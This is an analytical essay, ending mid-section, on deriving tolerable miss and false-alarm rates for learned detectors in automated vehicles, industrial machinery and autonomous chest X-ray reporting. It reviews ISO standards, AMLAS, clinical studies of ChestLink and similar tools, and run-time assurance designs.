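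Lala states that he attributes every death to a failure of human perception. If perception caused only some of them, the detector would have to be even better to match human drivers. He also notes that his model has a single sensor. The calculation also sets h = 1, meaning that each miss kills exactly one person, and ignores injuries. It allots all the tolerable deaths to misses, leaving none for faulty brakes or bad steering decisions.

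It also assumes that a miss is possible in every critical decision. If the object is a plastic bag nine times out of ten, the car encounters only ten people an hour, and the permitted share of missed people is ten times higher.

The number of decisions is perhaps the most arbitrary input. Lala himself suspects that people driving in difficult conditions make a critical decision every few seconds, not every 36 seconds. A chart by the self-driving company Five AI, reproduced in course slides from CDT-D2AIR (2025), assumes a decision every two seconds, or 1,800 an hour. The table shows how changing one assumption at a time affects Lala's city figure.

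| Assumption changed | Permitted miss rate per decision |
|---|---|
| None | 5.5 × 10⁻⁹ |
| A decision every two seconds | 3.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Misses may cause only a tenth of the tolerable deaths | 5.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Only one critical decision in ten involves a real person | 5.5 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Only one miss in 100 kills someone | 5.5 × 10⁻⁷ |

Dividing a car's journey into more decisions doesn't make the car more dangerous. By Five AI's count, a car makes five decisions while a pedestrian is in view for ten seconds, but it can hit the pedestrian only once. The unit used to count errors has to match the way errors cause accidents, which is difficult because a detector that misses someone once is likely to miss them again a moment later.

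The strictest and most lenient limits in the table differ by a factor of 1,800, so 5.5 × 10⁻⁹ is only a rough requirement. But a miss rate of 0.01% is about 180 times even the most lenient limit. On any of these assumptions, cars that relied only on a detector with that miss rate would kill more people than human drivers do.

### A separate limit for false alarms

A false alarm can be worse than the "rough ride" Lala describes, because a car that brakes hard for no reason may be hit from behind. Engineers can calculate a limit for this hazard in the same way.

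Suppose they accept one injury from needless braking per ten million hours of driving, and estimate that one needless hard stop in 1,000 injures someone. They can then allow

10⁻⁷ / 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁴

needless stops an hour, or one in 10,000 hours. A camera that takes 30 pictures a second takes 108,000 an hour. If one false detection were enough to trigger the brakes, the false-alarm rate would have to stay below about one in a billion pictures. These inputs are only illustrations, but they explain why cars usually need more than a single picture before they brake hard.

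The detector must meet the limits on misses and false alarms at the same operating threshold. If no threshold satisfies both, the engineers need a better detector or a different system around it, such as a car that slows gently while the detector's confidence is low.

### What the standards for road vehicles require

ISO 26262, the older standard for the safety of vehicle electronics, covers malfunctions such as a broken sensor or a programming mistake. A learned detector can cause an accident without any malfunction, for example by failing to recognise an obstacle in low sunlight while its camera and computer work perfectly. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers harm from functions that work as designed but not well enough, and from misuse that the manufacturer could have foreseen.

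Under ISO 21448, engineers look for conditions that could make the function fail dangerously, and try to reduce the number of dangerous conditions they haven't discovered. According to Abbaspour and colleagues, engineers also set acceptance criteria for the remaining risk and divide these into targets for types of scenario, which they can test in simulation, on a track or on the road. The standard doesn't set a single permitted miss rate for all pedestrian detectors, because the right limit depends on the vehicle.

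ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, adds guidance for components that use AI. Engineers derive requirements for the component from the vehicle's hazards, then link each one to requirements for the data. They test the component alone and as part of the vehicle. After release, they monitor it, and they must approve it again if they modify it. Reapproval matters for learned detectors because retraining can change the error rates used in the original calculation.

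Abbaspour and colleagues at the chipmaker Qualcomm argue that engineers sometimes stop before they reach any of this. Under ISO 26262, engineers rate a hazard by how severe the injuries could be, how often the situation arises, and how easily people could control it. The hazard then gets a safety level from A to D, or "QM" (quality management) if ordinary quality control is enough. Some engineers conclude that a component rated QM is irrelevant to safety.

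Their counterexample is a feature that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways. A learned component determines whether the car is on a suitable road. If it mistakes a road beside the motorway for the motorway, the car offers the feature, and the driver may accept. The car could then leave its lane and hit another vehicle. Under ISO 26262, this hazard gets a QM rating, partly on the grounds that the driver is responsible for checking that the road is suitable. But drivers may not know which conditions the feature needs. ISO 21448 requires a further assessment because an error could injure someone and the driver might not be able to prevent it.

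This case shows that a QM rating doesn't rule out harm, but not how often such harm occurs. The case is hypothetical, and Abbaspour and colleagues assume that its risk is above the acceptable level. Their limits also show how hard it is to connect a component to a hazard. The researchers would allow at most one false classification in ten hours, and they mention one undesired event per million kilometres as a possible target for the vehicle. At 100 kilometres an hour, a vehicle covers 1,000 kilometres in ten hours, so the limit meets the target only if no more than one false classification in 1,000 leads to an undesired event. They don't estimate that share.

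They also require at least 99% of classifications to be correct. They want the component to update its confidence score five times a second. If it also classified the road that often, an error rate of 1% would mean 180 wrong classifications an hour. The two requirements are compatible only if errors are counted differently in each.

### AMLAS, stage by stage

AMLAS is a method from the University of York for building a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in stated operating conditions. AMLAS covers only the learned component, and the resulting safety case becomes part of the one for the whole system. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the method's six stages with a detector that finds stop signs for an automated car.

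In the scoping stage, engineers decide what the component must do to keep the car safe, without considering how it works. They might ask how many stop signs a careful driver misses per 1,000 miles, and divide by the number of signs over that distance to get a permitted miss rate per sign. Each sign appears in many video frames, so they can work out how many of those frames the detector must find it in.

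Paterson and colleagues require the detector to find a sign in 95% of the frames in which it is within 80 metres, and to estimate position to within 1.2 metres of the true position. The false-alarm rate must be below 1% per frame, because a car that stops unexpectedly may be hit from behind. They don't publish the calculations behind these numbers, so the numbers are best read as examples of the form a requirement should take. At 30 frames a second, a rate of 1% would allow about 1,000 false stop signs an hour, which could be safe only if other software filtered out most of them.

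The requirements stage translates these limits into measures that machine-learning developers use. Paterson and colleagues choose mean average precision, a score that combines missed signs, false alarms and badly placed detections. It must be at least 0.90, including in specified amounts of rain, fog and glare, and when signs are damaged or partly hidden. Expert review or simulation then tests whether a component that meets these requirements would keep the car safe.

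This choice of score is questionable. Kurzidem, Matic-Flierl and colleagues, in *Dependable Person Detection using AI in Industrial Environments*, consider mean average precision unsuitable because it can hide dangerous errors. A detector could miss more signs and still keep its score by raising fewer false alarms. Paterson and colleagues acknowledge that engineers would have to show that a score of 0.90 guarantees each of the original limits, but testing those limits directly would be simpler.

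The data stage requires the training and test images to be relevant to the place where the car will drive, correctly labelled, balanced between types of sign, and complete enough to cover the expected conditions. In the example, the images come from Germany but the car will drive in Britain, so the developers have to remove signs that British roads don't use. They also find too few images of heavy rain and add artificial ones. They keep a separate set of images for the final check and don't show it to the people who train the detector.

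In the learning stage, developers train many candidate detectors and record the reasons for their choices. If several candidates meet the limits on both misses and false alarms, the developers choose among them by considering what each kind of error would make the car do.

In the verification stage, engineers test the chosen detector on the images kept back earlier, which deliberately include many difficult ones, such as half-hidden signs in fog and poor light. They can thicken artificial fog in the images until the detector no longer meets its requirement, then compare that thickness with the thickest fog they expect on the road. In the deployment stage, they install the detector in the car and test whether the original safety requirements still hold. A failure at any stage can send them back to an earlier one, for instance to collect more data.

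Reviewers can use AMLAS to trace a training image or a test result back to a hazard. AMLAS doesn't determine how much harm is tolerable, because Hawkins and colleagues treat this as an input from experts or regulators. The safety case also explicitly assumes that the analysis of the whole vehicle identified the right requirements. If that analysis missed a hazard, a detector could pass all six stages and still be dangerous.

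### From video frames to accidents

Requirement studies for particular systems have produced limits that look inconsistent with Lala's. *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings* (Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues, 2020) allows a detector to miss a pedestrian in up to one frame in five, because the car's camera takes 30 pictures a second and the software that receives the detections ignores changes that last a single frame. One missed frame therefore has no effect on the braking, whereas Lala assumes that every miss is fatal.

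Gauerhof and colleagues use the car's braking performance to set the distance at which the detector must work. They assume a speed of 60 kilometres an hour and braking on a damp road that slows the car by 20 kilometres an hour each second, and conclude that the car needs about 50 metres to stop. Steady braking at that rate would take only 25 metres, so requiring the detector to recognise pedestrians at 50 metres leaves another 25 metres, or one and a half seconds at the initial speed, for the system to react. They also require the pedestrian's estimated position to be within 50 centimetres of the truth. They don't set a tolerable number of deaths, so engineers can learn from their limits what the braking system needs, but not how many people the car would still hit.

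Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *A Case Study on Defining Traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements*, try to derive a detector's limits from the harm its system can cause. Their system keeps a car in the centre of its lane on an American highway, and the car may leave the safe area less than once in 100 million hours. They allot a little under half of this to errors in the car's estimated position, which may not be wrong by more than 0.66 metres for more than 143 frames in a row. From this they conclude that the lane detector must find more than 91% of lane markings, and that more than 99.5% of the markings it reports must be real.

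The large difference between the two limits makes some sense. When the detector finds no markings, the tracking software can extrapolate from earlier frames for up to 0.94 seconds. A false marking is harder to compensate for, because it can shift the car's estimate of the lane's position.

The step from accidents to frames is the weakest part of the derivation. Shahbeigi and colleagues assume that the risk from a persistent error grows by a factor of 1.05 per frame, and that it must still be below 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ after 143 frames. They say this permits errors in up to 2.7% of frames. But a probability that starts at 2.7% and grows can't end at 6 × 10⁻¹⁰, so the published explanation must be incomplete. They then relax the limit to 11.1%, arguing that other parts of the system provide protection and that validation results support the change, but they don't calculate how much protection those parts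 provide. They leave the full derivations to a later paper. Until those appear, the study is better evidence that engineers can write such a chain of requirements than that these percentages would keep the car in its lane.

Shahbeigi and colleagues also point out that a low average error rate does not protect against an error that recurs whenever the same conditions arise. Developers have to find and remove such errors. If testing reveals a reproducible failure, they must repeat the safety process.

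In their machinery study, Kurzidem and colleagues at the German research institute Fraunhofer IKS ran into this problem with a detector that stops a robot arm when a person comes near. The relevant machinery standards require fewer than one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours (10⁻⁵ an hour). In a test with 7,532 labelled people, the detector missed 1,897, or about 25%. The test deliberately included difficult cases, such as people hidden behind the boxes they were carrying, so the miss rate in ordinary use may be lower.

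The researchers calculated that the system could meet the limit by combining nine frames. If each frame has a 25.18% chance of missing the person, the chance that all nine do is

0.2518⁹ ≈ 4 × 10⁻⁶,

which is below 10⁻⁵. Kurzidem and colleagues add that this works only if the misses are independent, and their own examples suggest that they often aren't. A worker who crouches to tie a shoe, for instance, is in the same unusual position in all nine frames.

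The calculation also compares a chance of missing a person over one group of nine frames, 4 × 10⁻⁶, with a limit that applies to an hour. If people approached the arm 100 times an hour and the system had nine frames to notice each of them, it would miss about 4 × 10⁻⁴ approaches an hour, which is 40 times the limit if each miss counts as a dangerous failure. At ten frames a second, nine frames take 0.9 seconds, during which a person walking at the study's assumed top speed of 1.6 metres a second would get 1.4 metres closer to the arm.

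A limit also has to hold wherever the system will operate. Sahu and Carlan (2024), in *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components*, tested a stop-sign detector that missed 3.3% of signs in ordinary pictures and 32.6% when they added artificial snow. They also tested a system that marks railway track in pictures. The average overlap between its markings and the correct ones fell from 58% to 44% in artificial fog.

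In the railway test, Sahu and Carlan checked whether the pictures covered the pairs of conditions and objects on their list, and found 712 of 714. Fog wasn't on the list, so it was easy to overlook and the coverage looked almost complete.

Sahu and Carlan say that engineers should take their targets from the system's safety requirements, but neither test started from a tolerable rate of harm. The results therefore show that snow and fog matter, but not whether 3.3% was acceptable to begin with. The railway score is especially hard to interpret, because an overlap of 44% could mean that the system blurs the edges of every track or that it misses some tracks entirely. The second error seems far more likely to cause an accident.

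### Whether the calculation is worth doing

Someone who prefers fixed limits could reasonably object that these derivations only replace one convention with several guesses. Nobody knows exactly how many critical decisions a car makes in an hour, and changing this input moved Lala's limit by a factor of 18. Engineers can also adjust the guesses until their detector passes. Shahbeigi and colleagues relaxed their limit partly because of validation results. They may have had good reasons, but they let the detector's performance influence the standard it had to meet.

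Kurzidem and colleagues accept much of this criticism. They think developers cannot derive definitive performance limits for a learned component at the start, and should revise the requirements as they learn how it fails. This is sensible as long as the tolerable rate of harm stays fixed, because if engineers may also raise that rate whenever the detector falls short, the limit no longer constrains them.

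The best defence of the derivation is that its guesses are open to inspection. A critic who thinks that one needless stop in 50 causes an injury, rather than one in 1,000, can put that number in and see how the limit changes. Engineers can also replace some guesses with measurements, for instance by counting how often pedestrians cross in front of a car. A fixed limit of 90% also depends on assumptions about exposure and harm, but they are unstated. Where the inputs are very uncertain, engineers should calculate a range and use the strictest limit in it, or treat the answer as only an order-of-magnitude estimate.

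A more practical objection is that detectors may be unable to meet the limits. Lala's limit is thousands of times stricter than the performance he considers excellent, and showing that a detector meets it would take an enormous amount of testing. If regulators applied the limit to the detector alone, they might have to ban automated cars, even those that would be safer than human drivers.

Safety engineers reply that the limit applies to the whole chain from error to harm, so the calculation shows how much protection has to come from elsewhere. Suppose a detector misses one person in 10,000 and Lala's other assumptions hold. The rest of the system must then prevent all but one in 18,000 of those misses from causing a death. A radar that notices 999 of every 1,000 people the camera misses would provide most of this. If the car also drove slowly enough that only one in 20 of the remaining misses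 was fatal, the rate of fatal misses would be

10⁻⁴ × 10⁻³ × 0.05 = 5 × 10⁻⁹,

which is just within the limit. Hawkins and colleagues similarly allow engineers to relax the requirements on a learned component when other components, which don't use machine learning, can do part of its job.

This reply is convincing only if the other safeguards work when the detector fails. A radar that often misses the same people as the camera would add much less protection than the calculation suggests. Lala thinks that combining different sensors helps a car detect an object but is less useful for identifying it, which is the step that depends most on machine learning. If so, the radar might detect an object ahead without distinguishing a person from a plastic bag.

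When no safeguard closes the gap, Kurzidem and colleagues say that engineers must renegotiate the requirement based on how the system will be used. A factory could keep people behind a light barrier, or run the robot arm more slowly so that a collision does less damage. Either change would give up some of the productivity the detector was supposed to provide.

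## The view that the detector must match the person it replaces

Deriving a limit from harm requires deciding how many deaths or injuries are tolerable and estimating how often a miss hurts someone. Many people, especially in medicine, prefer to use human performance as the benchmark, which avoids both steps. They argue that society already lives with the mistakes of radiologists and drivers, so a detector that makes no more mistakes than the person it replaces does no added harm.

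In the safety engineers' formula, the expected harm from misses is n × m × h: targets, times the miss rate, times the chance that a miss leads to harm. The detector does no more harm than the person if

n × m_detector × h ≤ n × m_person × h.

The terms n and h cancel, leaving m_detector ≤ m_person, only if the detector and the person face the same cases and their misses are equally harmful.

People who hold this view also point out that refusing a detector can delay diagnosis. According to Nash and colleagues, the United Kingdom has 30% fewer radiologists than it needs, and about 330,000 X-rays have waited more than 30 days for a report. A patient whose tumour is on an unread X-ray goes untreated, just as if the tumour had been missed. In *Dr. Aditya Kale*, an interview on Oxipit's website, a radiologist who audits algorithms at University Hospital Birmingham suggests that autonomous reporting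 could cut a wait of, say, three days to a few minutes. He adds that further evidence is needed to show that this improves patients' health.

Some hospital managers also want to save money. Futurism's *America's Largest Hospital System Ready to Start Replacing Radiologists With AI* quotes the head of New York's public hospitals, who expects "major savings" if radiologists look only at the images that software flags. A radiologist quoted in the same article replies that patients would die.

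### How ChestLink divides the work

Oxipit (2022) announced ChestLink's European certification in March 2022 and described it as the first for medical imaging software that makes a diagnosis on its own. The Verge's *Autonomous X-ray-analyzing AI is cleared in the EU* notes that a CE mark requires less evaluation than FDA clearance, and reports Oxipit's claim that the software made no "clinically relevant" errors in its pilot programmes.

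ChestLink reports only the X-rays it classifies as normal with high confidence and leaves the rest to a radiologist. Its false alarms create no extra work, because a radiologist would have read those X-rays anyway, but no radiologist sees the abnormal X-rays it misses. It therefore makes sense to set the threshold so that the software misses very little, even if it clears only a minority of healthy patients.

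### The first Danish comparison

Plesner, Müller and colleagues, in *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI*, compared ChestLink with the reports radiologists had written for the same patients. The two-by-two table near the start uses data from this study of 1,529 Danish X-rays. Diagnostic Imaging's *Autonomous AI Shows Nearly 27 Percent Higher Sensitivity than Radiology Reports* adds the specificity of the radiologists' reports.

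| | ChestLink | Radiologists' reports |
|---|---|---|
| Abnormal X-rays found | 1,090 of 1,100 (99.1%) | 779 of 1,078 (72.3%) |
| Critical X-rays found | 616 of 617 (99.8%) | 558 of 597 (93.5%) |
| Specificity | 28.0% | 91.8% |

The software missed far fewer abnormalities than the radiologists, but the researchers call this comparison "not meaningful". A radiologist who flagged 72% of healthy patients, as the software did, would also miss very little. Of the 299 abnormalities missing from the reports, 190 were unremarkable ones that these hospitals don't routinely report, so the researchers think the radiologists' figure of 72.3% is probably too low. This reason applies less to the figure for critical findings, because a radiologist who sees a critical finding would normally mention it.

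Looking only at the 130 X-rays that ChestLink would have reported by itself is more useful, since radiologists would still have read the other 1,399. Ten of the 130 were abnormal. *AI Accurately Identifies Normal and Abnormal Chest X-rays* (2023), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, describes the only critical one, a faint pneumonia in a 44-year-old man with chest pain. The radiologist had missed it too. The other nine were minor, such as an extra rib or slight wear in the spine, and the release shows four that radiologists had also called normal. ChestLink would therefore have added at most five misses, none critical, to those the hospitals already made.

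This is good evidence for letting the software act, but it comes from very few X-rays. If one in 50 of ChestLink's normal reports missed a critical finding that a radiologist would have caught, a sample of 130 would still include none of these errors about one time in fourteen.

The benefit was also small. ChestLink correctly cleared 7.8% of all X-rays, and 11.6% of those from outpatients, who are healthier on average. It may do better in primary care. Oxipit reported a sensitivity of 99.8% and a specificity of 36.4% on 10,000 X-rays from Finnish health centres, with no critical misses, but these figures come from the company's own summary of a preprint.

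### Equal numbers of misses, unequal harm

Plesner also led *Using AI to Identify Unremarkable Chest Radiographs for Automatic Reporting* (2024), which tested another commercial tool on X-rays from 1,961 Danish patients. In one comparison, the researchers set the tool's threshold so that it missed as many abnormal X-rays as the radiologists' reports did. A chest radiologist then graded every miss without knowing whether the software or a person had made it.

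| Severity of the miss | Software | Radiologists' reports |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | 27 | 14 |
| Clinically significant | 51 | 44 |
| Clinically insignificant | 80 | 100 |
| Total, of 1,231 abnormal X-rays | 158 | 158 |

The total number of misses was about equal, but the software made almost twice as many critical ones, a difference that chance would rarely produce (p = 0.01). In the formula above, h does not cancel because it was higher for the software's misses.

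The software's critical misses fell to the radiologists' level only once its sensitivity reached 95.4%. At that setting it missed about 57 abnormal X-rays in total, about a third of the radiologists' 158.

In RSNA's *AI Can Help Rule Out Abnormal Pathology on Chest X-Rays*, Plesner suggests that the difference arises because radiologists take the patient's clinical situation into account and the software doesn't. One 67-year-old woman had a tumour that looked like a harmless thickening of the lining around the lung. The radiologist mentioned it in the report and sent her for a CT scan. The software missed it when the threshold was set for 98% sensitivity, but not at 99%. Sometimes the software did better, as when it caught a 30-year-old woman's enlarged lymph nodes, which her radiologist had missed.

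ChestLink also works without the patient's earlier X-rays, according to a 2023 RSNA press release, so it can't detect that a small spot is new since last year. Even a correct "normal" result may be incomplete. Nash and colleagues give the example of a lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss, who may need a CT scan even if the X-ray looks normal.

The severity comparison gives a strong reason to set a separate limit for critical misses, but it doesn't show that ChestLink makes worse errors than radiologists. It used a different tool, at a setting much less cautious than anyone would choose for unsupervised reports, and a single radiologist graded the misses.

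Software errors can also repeat differently from human ones. In his interview with Oxipit, Kale warns that errors would multiply if the whole National Health Service (NHS) used one product. Radiologists' errors multiply across the country too, so this alone doesn't justify a stricter standard for software. A more serious worry is that software may miss the same tumour repeatedly. Radiologists overlook different things, so when a patient returns, a second one may catch what the first missed. If every hospital uses the same software, a patient with a kind of tumour it can't recognise may get a normal report each time.

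### When the human report is the truth

The largest British test of ChestLink compared it with clinicians' reports. AuntMinnie's *Study validates commercial AI for autonomous chest x-ray reporting* previews the results, which a Birmingham team presented at a conference. The team collected 82,761 reports and used a language-processing program to sort them into normal and abnormal. ChestLink classified 9,821 of the X-rays as normal. Clinicians had reported an abnormality in 426 of these (4.3%), and the team judged 15 of the disagreements clinically significant, or 0.15% of the X-rays ChestLink classified as normal.

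Fifteen in 9,821 is a low rate, and the sample is much larger than the Danish one. Kale gives figures for what appears to be a later, larger version of the project, in which ChestLink would have reported just under 15,000 X-rays from one year at his hospital. At the same rate, about 23 patients a year would get a normal report despite a significant abnormality that a clinician had noticed.

We can't tell from those 23 whether the software is worse than the clinicians. When the clinicians' reports are treated as the truth, clinicians never miss anything by definition, so the software can at best tie with them. But this method also hides some of the software's errors. Suppose there are 1,000 abnormal X-rays. The clinicians miss 100, the software misses 100, and 60 of these are the same X-rays. If we score the software against the clinicians' reports, only 900 X-rays count as abnormal and the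 software appears to miss 40 of them, or 4.4%, when its real miss rate is 10%. The 60 shared misses count as correct, and the 40 abnormalities that only the software noticed count as false alarms.

The direction of the bias therefore depends on how often the software and the clinicians make the same mistakes, which such a study can't measure. Extra review can correct some of the bias. Kale says that the disagreement rate fell from 4% to 1% after a consultant radiologist reviewed the images again, which suggests that most of the apparent misses were mistakes in the original reports or in how the program sorted them. But reviewing only the disagreements can't find errors that the software and the clinicians both made.

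Storey, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *AI Triage of Normal Chest Radiographs*, had the same difficulty with another product. They ran a silent trial, in which the software analyses live cases but nobody acts on its output, on 63,083 X-rays at five NHS sites. They had to discard 412 cases in which a program had misclassified the radiologist's report. Experts then found 31 clinically significant misses. Storey and colleagues reported this as 0.05% of all the X-rays in the trial. The software had called only 12,422 of them normal, so a patient with a normal result had about a 0.25% (one in 400) chance of a significant miss.

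A panel of radiologists is a better reference standard than a single report, but it has a similar weakness. Dyer, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness of an Artificial Intelligence Solution for Diagnosis of Normal Chest X-Rays*, tested software from their own company, Behold.ai, on 4,060 NHS X-rays. Two radiologists read each image separately and a third settled disagreements. The software missed 28 of the 2,258 abnormal X-rays, and in every case one of the two radiologists had also called the image normal.

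Dyer and colleagues conclude that these findings were subtle or open to interpretation. Their data support this, because the software missed none of the roughly 1,700 abnormalities that both radiologists recognised. However, the test can't reveal abnormalities that both radiologists and the software missed. As with the handheld eye camera, finding those requires a better source than the same image, such as a CT scan or a record of who later developed cancer.

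Dyer and colleagues also report that 96% of the software's "normal" decisions were right, compared with 89% of the radiologists'. This comparison favours the software because it cleared only the 751 X-rays that were easiest for it to clear, while the radiologists had to decide on all 4,060. A fairer test would compare the two on the same 751 images.

### Why the share of cleared X-rays varies so much

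In their 2026 review, Vasilev and colleagues found that software could handle anywhere from 15.0% to 99.8% of chest X-rays without a radiologist. This range says little about which software is better, because the result depends heavily on who gets X-rayed:

share cleared = (share normal × specificity) + (share abnormal × miss rate).

The 99.8% figure comes from an Indian study of about a million X-rays, of which 0.3% were abnormal. The software missed 1,011 of the 3,033 abnormal ones, or a third. Someone who labelled every X-ray normal would have cleared all of them and been right 99.7% of the time. In the Danish hospitals, 72% of the X-rays were abnormal, so even a perfect detector could have cleared only 28%.

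The bottom of the range is also wrong. The review lists 28.0% for the Danish study, but this is the share of normal X-rays that ChestLink cleared, while the figures for the other studies are shares of all X-rays. ChestLink cleared 130 of all 1,529 X-rays in the Danish study, or 8.5%, so the range should start there.

Vasilev and colleagues suggest that hospitals can expect about 54.8%, the share in a Moscow screening programme with more than half a million X-rays. Vasilev was also the first author of the Moscow study. According to the review, the software there raised no false alarms among 315,201 normal X-rays, whereas ChestLink flagged 72% of the normal ones in Denmark. The software differed, and screening is easier than hospital work, but the gap is so large that the two studies probably counted false alarms differently.

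The reviewers rate the certainty of the evidence as low, yet conclude that the software is ready for clinical practice. They rely partly on three studies in which software outperformed radiologists, but these have the same problem as the first Danish comparison. In one, the software found 98% of abnormal X-rays and the radiologists 48%, but the software recognised only 38% of the normal ones and the radiologists 96%. A hospital can use the share of X-rays cleared to estimate how much work it might save, but to judge whether patients would be as safe as before, it needs to compare how many abnormalities the software and the radiologists miss, and how serious those are, on the X-rays that the software would take over.

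### Who bears the errors

A detector can match a radiologist on average and still be worse for some patients. Dyer and colleagues report no statistically significant differences between age groups in how often a "normal" decision was right or in how well the software's scores separated normal from abnormal images. But the miss rates by age, which can be calculated from their published counts, look very different.

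| Age | Abnormal X-rays | Missed | Miss rate | "Normal" decisions that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 50 | 339 | 18 | 5.3% | 96% |
| 50 and over | 1,911 | 10 | 0.5% | 96% |

The software was ten times as likely to miss an abnormality in a younger patient as in an older one. It cleared about half of the X-rays from patients under 30 and almost none from patients over 80, whose images usually show some sign of age or disease. An older patient's tumour may therefore reach a radiologist because the software flagged something else, while a young patient's X-ray may have nothing else to flag.

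This doesn't prove that young patients would be worse off with the software. The radiologists in the study missed about 12% of abnormalities on average, more than twice the software's miss rate for young patients, but Dyer and colleagues don't report the radiologists' misses by age. Someone who takes the view seriously should want that comparison, because the software's excellent results for older patients don't benefit younger ones.

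### Which person sets the benchmark

Vasilev and colleagues cite studies in which radiologists' sensitivity on chest X-rays ranged from 53.6% to 95.5%, depending on the radiologist's experience and the disease. A detector with a sensitivity of 80% would be more sensitive than some radiologists and much less sensitive than others.

The average radiologist is a natural benchmark if the aim is to keep the total number of misses from rising. But software that matches the national average may be worse than the doctors at a specialist hospital, so patients there could be worse off. Requiring the software to match an expert would protect those patients, but it could rule out software that would help patients elsewhere.

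The most defensible comparison is with whoever would otherwise have read the image. At night in an emergency department, this may be an emergency physician with no radiologist to ask. *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology* describes a sample of 261 bone X-rays in which software and emergency physicians each found 87.5% of the fractures. If a radiologist normally reads the X-ray the next morning and corrects the mistakes, the software has to match the physician and the radiologist together. Matching the physician may be enough if the X-ray would wait 30 days for a radiologist.

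If software only has to match the person it replaces, the standard it must meet falls as a hospital's staffing gets worse. A health service could then justify poor software by pointing to a shortage that it could have fixed by hiring. Nash and colleagues propose instead that software should be non-inferior to the Royal College of Radiologists' standards for people who report chest X-rays. This avoids the problem because those standards don't fall when a hospital loses staff.

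"Non-inferior" means no worse by more than a margin chosen in advance. *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation* cites a large study in which readers found missed abnormalities in 18.5% of software-written chest reports and 17.8% of radiologists' reports. The software's measured rate is acceptable with a margin of one percentage point but not with a margin of half a point. A regulator who sets the margin is again deciding how much extra harm to tolerate, a judgement that the human benchmark was supposed to make unnecessary.

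The radiologists' accuracy may also change. Nash and colleagues worry that once software removes the clearly normal X-rays, radiologists will face a more tiring list of difficult cases and may lose their sense of what normal looks like. If they then miss more of the abnormalities that the software passes on, patients could be worse off even if the software matches the old miss rate. A test on stored X-rays can't measure this effect, because radiologists read those X-rays with the normal ones still mixed in.

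### The careful and competent driver

The same approach is popular for automated cars. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires safety principles under which these cars will be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". This standard is stricter than matching the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones.

United Nations Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, sets a similar standard using numbers. When another car cuts in, the automated car should avoid any collision that a model driver could have avoided. The model driver takes 0.4 seconds to recognise the danger and another 0.75 seconds to start braking, during which a car moving at 60 kilometres an hour travels about 19 metres.

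This benchmark sets no miss rate for the car's detector. A car whose detector needs half a second longer than a person to recognise the danger could still pass if its brakes respond almost at once. The model also leaves out some of what a careful driver does, such as slowing down near a school before any child is in sight.

Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, published a comparison with human drivers in 2025, based on 56.7 million miles its cars had driven up to that January. Its researchers estimated that the cars had 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had in the same areas, and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. The company analysed its own cars. The benchmark was the general population of drivers, so the result doesn't directly show that the cars are safer than a careful and competent driver. There were also too few miles to show whether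 the cars cause fewer deaths. At about 1.4 deaths per 100 million miles, the rate implied by Lala's figures, human drivers would be expected to cause fewer than one death over that distance.

Even a convincing result would apply to the whole vehicle, including its laser sensors, its speed and the routes the company chose. Waymo's cars might crash rarely because their detector seldom misses a pedestrian, or because they drive so cautiously that most misses do no harm.

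## The view that a learned detector needs limited authority and an independent check

If Waymo's cars avoid crashes partly by driving cautiously, a vehicle can be safer than its detector. Safety engineers who distrust learned components want systems designed to be safer in this way. They point out that every test leaves out situations nobody thought of, and that a learned detector may fail in one of them without warning. They would therefore let it act only if the rest of the system can cope with its failure.

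*Verifiable Obstacle Detection* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) lists four fatal crashes of cars with automated driving functions. In three of them, the software failed to detect a large object ahead, such as a truck. In the fourth, it kept reclassifying a pedestrian and ended up ignoring them. Four crashes can't show how often detectors cause accidents, but these failures were basic, because the software only needed to detect that something was ahead, not identify it.

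Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) explain a general design for handling such failures, called run time assurance, in their tutorial *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*. A primary controller, which may be a neural network or a person, proposes an action. A simpler component lets the action through if it is safe and otherwise replaces it. Engineers then have to verify only the simpler component, and don't have to repeat that work each time developers retrain the network. Hobbs and colleagues add that the design should increase confidence in a system and should not be used to justify a primary controller that nobody has reason to trust.

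### Limiting what the detector can trigger

The simplest protection is to cap the detector's authority so that its worst error does only tolerable harm. Suppose an insulin pump acts on a glucose sensor that reads 250 mg/dL when the patient's true blood sugar is 120, and each unit of insulin lowers blood sugar by 50. A pump aiming for 100 would give three units, enough to lower the true value by 150 and kill the patient. If the pump may give only half a unit at a time, the same error lowers the true value to 95.

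A cap on each action isn't enough if the error persists. A pump that repeats the half unit every five minutes will have given all three units after 25 minutes, so it also needs a cap on the total dose over several hours. But when a patient's blood sugar really is 250 and they need the three units, both caps make the pump bring it down more slowly.

Limiting a detector's actions also does nothing about misses. If a car's detector overlooks a pedestrian, it doesn't matter how hard it is allowed to brake. To limit the harm from misses, engineers have to restrict the situations in which the system depends on the detector, for example by keeping a shuttle at walking pace.

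For some tasks, a detector with enough authority to be useful can still make an intolerable error, so it also needs a check that can catch the error. All ChestLink can do alone is report an X-ray as normal, but that is enough to send home a patient with a tumour. A weapon that may fire only once can still kill a civilian.

### An obstacle check that engineers can analyse

Bansal and colleagues examined Depth Clustering, an existing algorithm that could provide an independent check on a learned detector in cars. It finds obstacles with a lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser beams. The algorithm uses geometry and learns nothing from data, so they could work out mathematically which obstacles it detects.

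The lidar's lasers sit one above another, so each vertical slice of the scene produces a column of points. The algorithm treats the lowest point as ground. Working upwards, it calculates the slope of the line from each point to the next. On a flat road the slope is zero. Where the slope changes by more than 10 degrees, the algorithm marks an obstacle.

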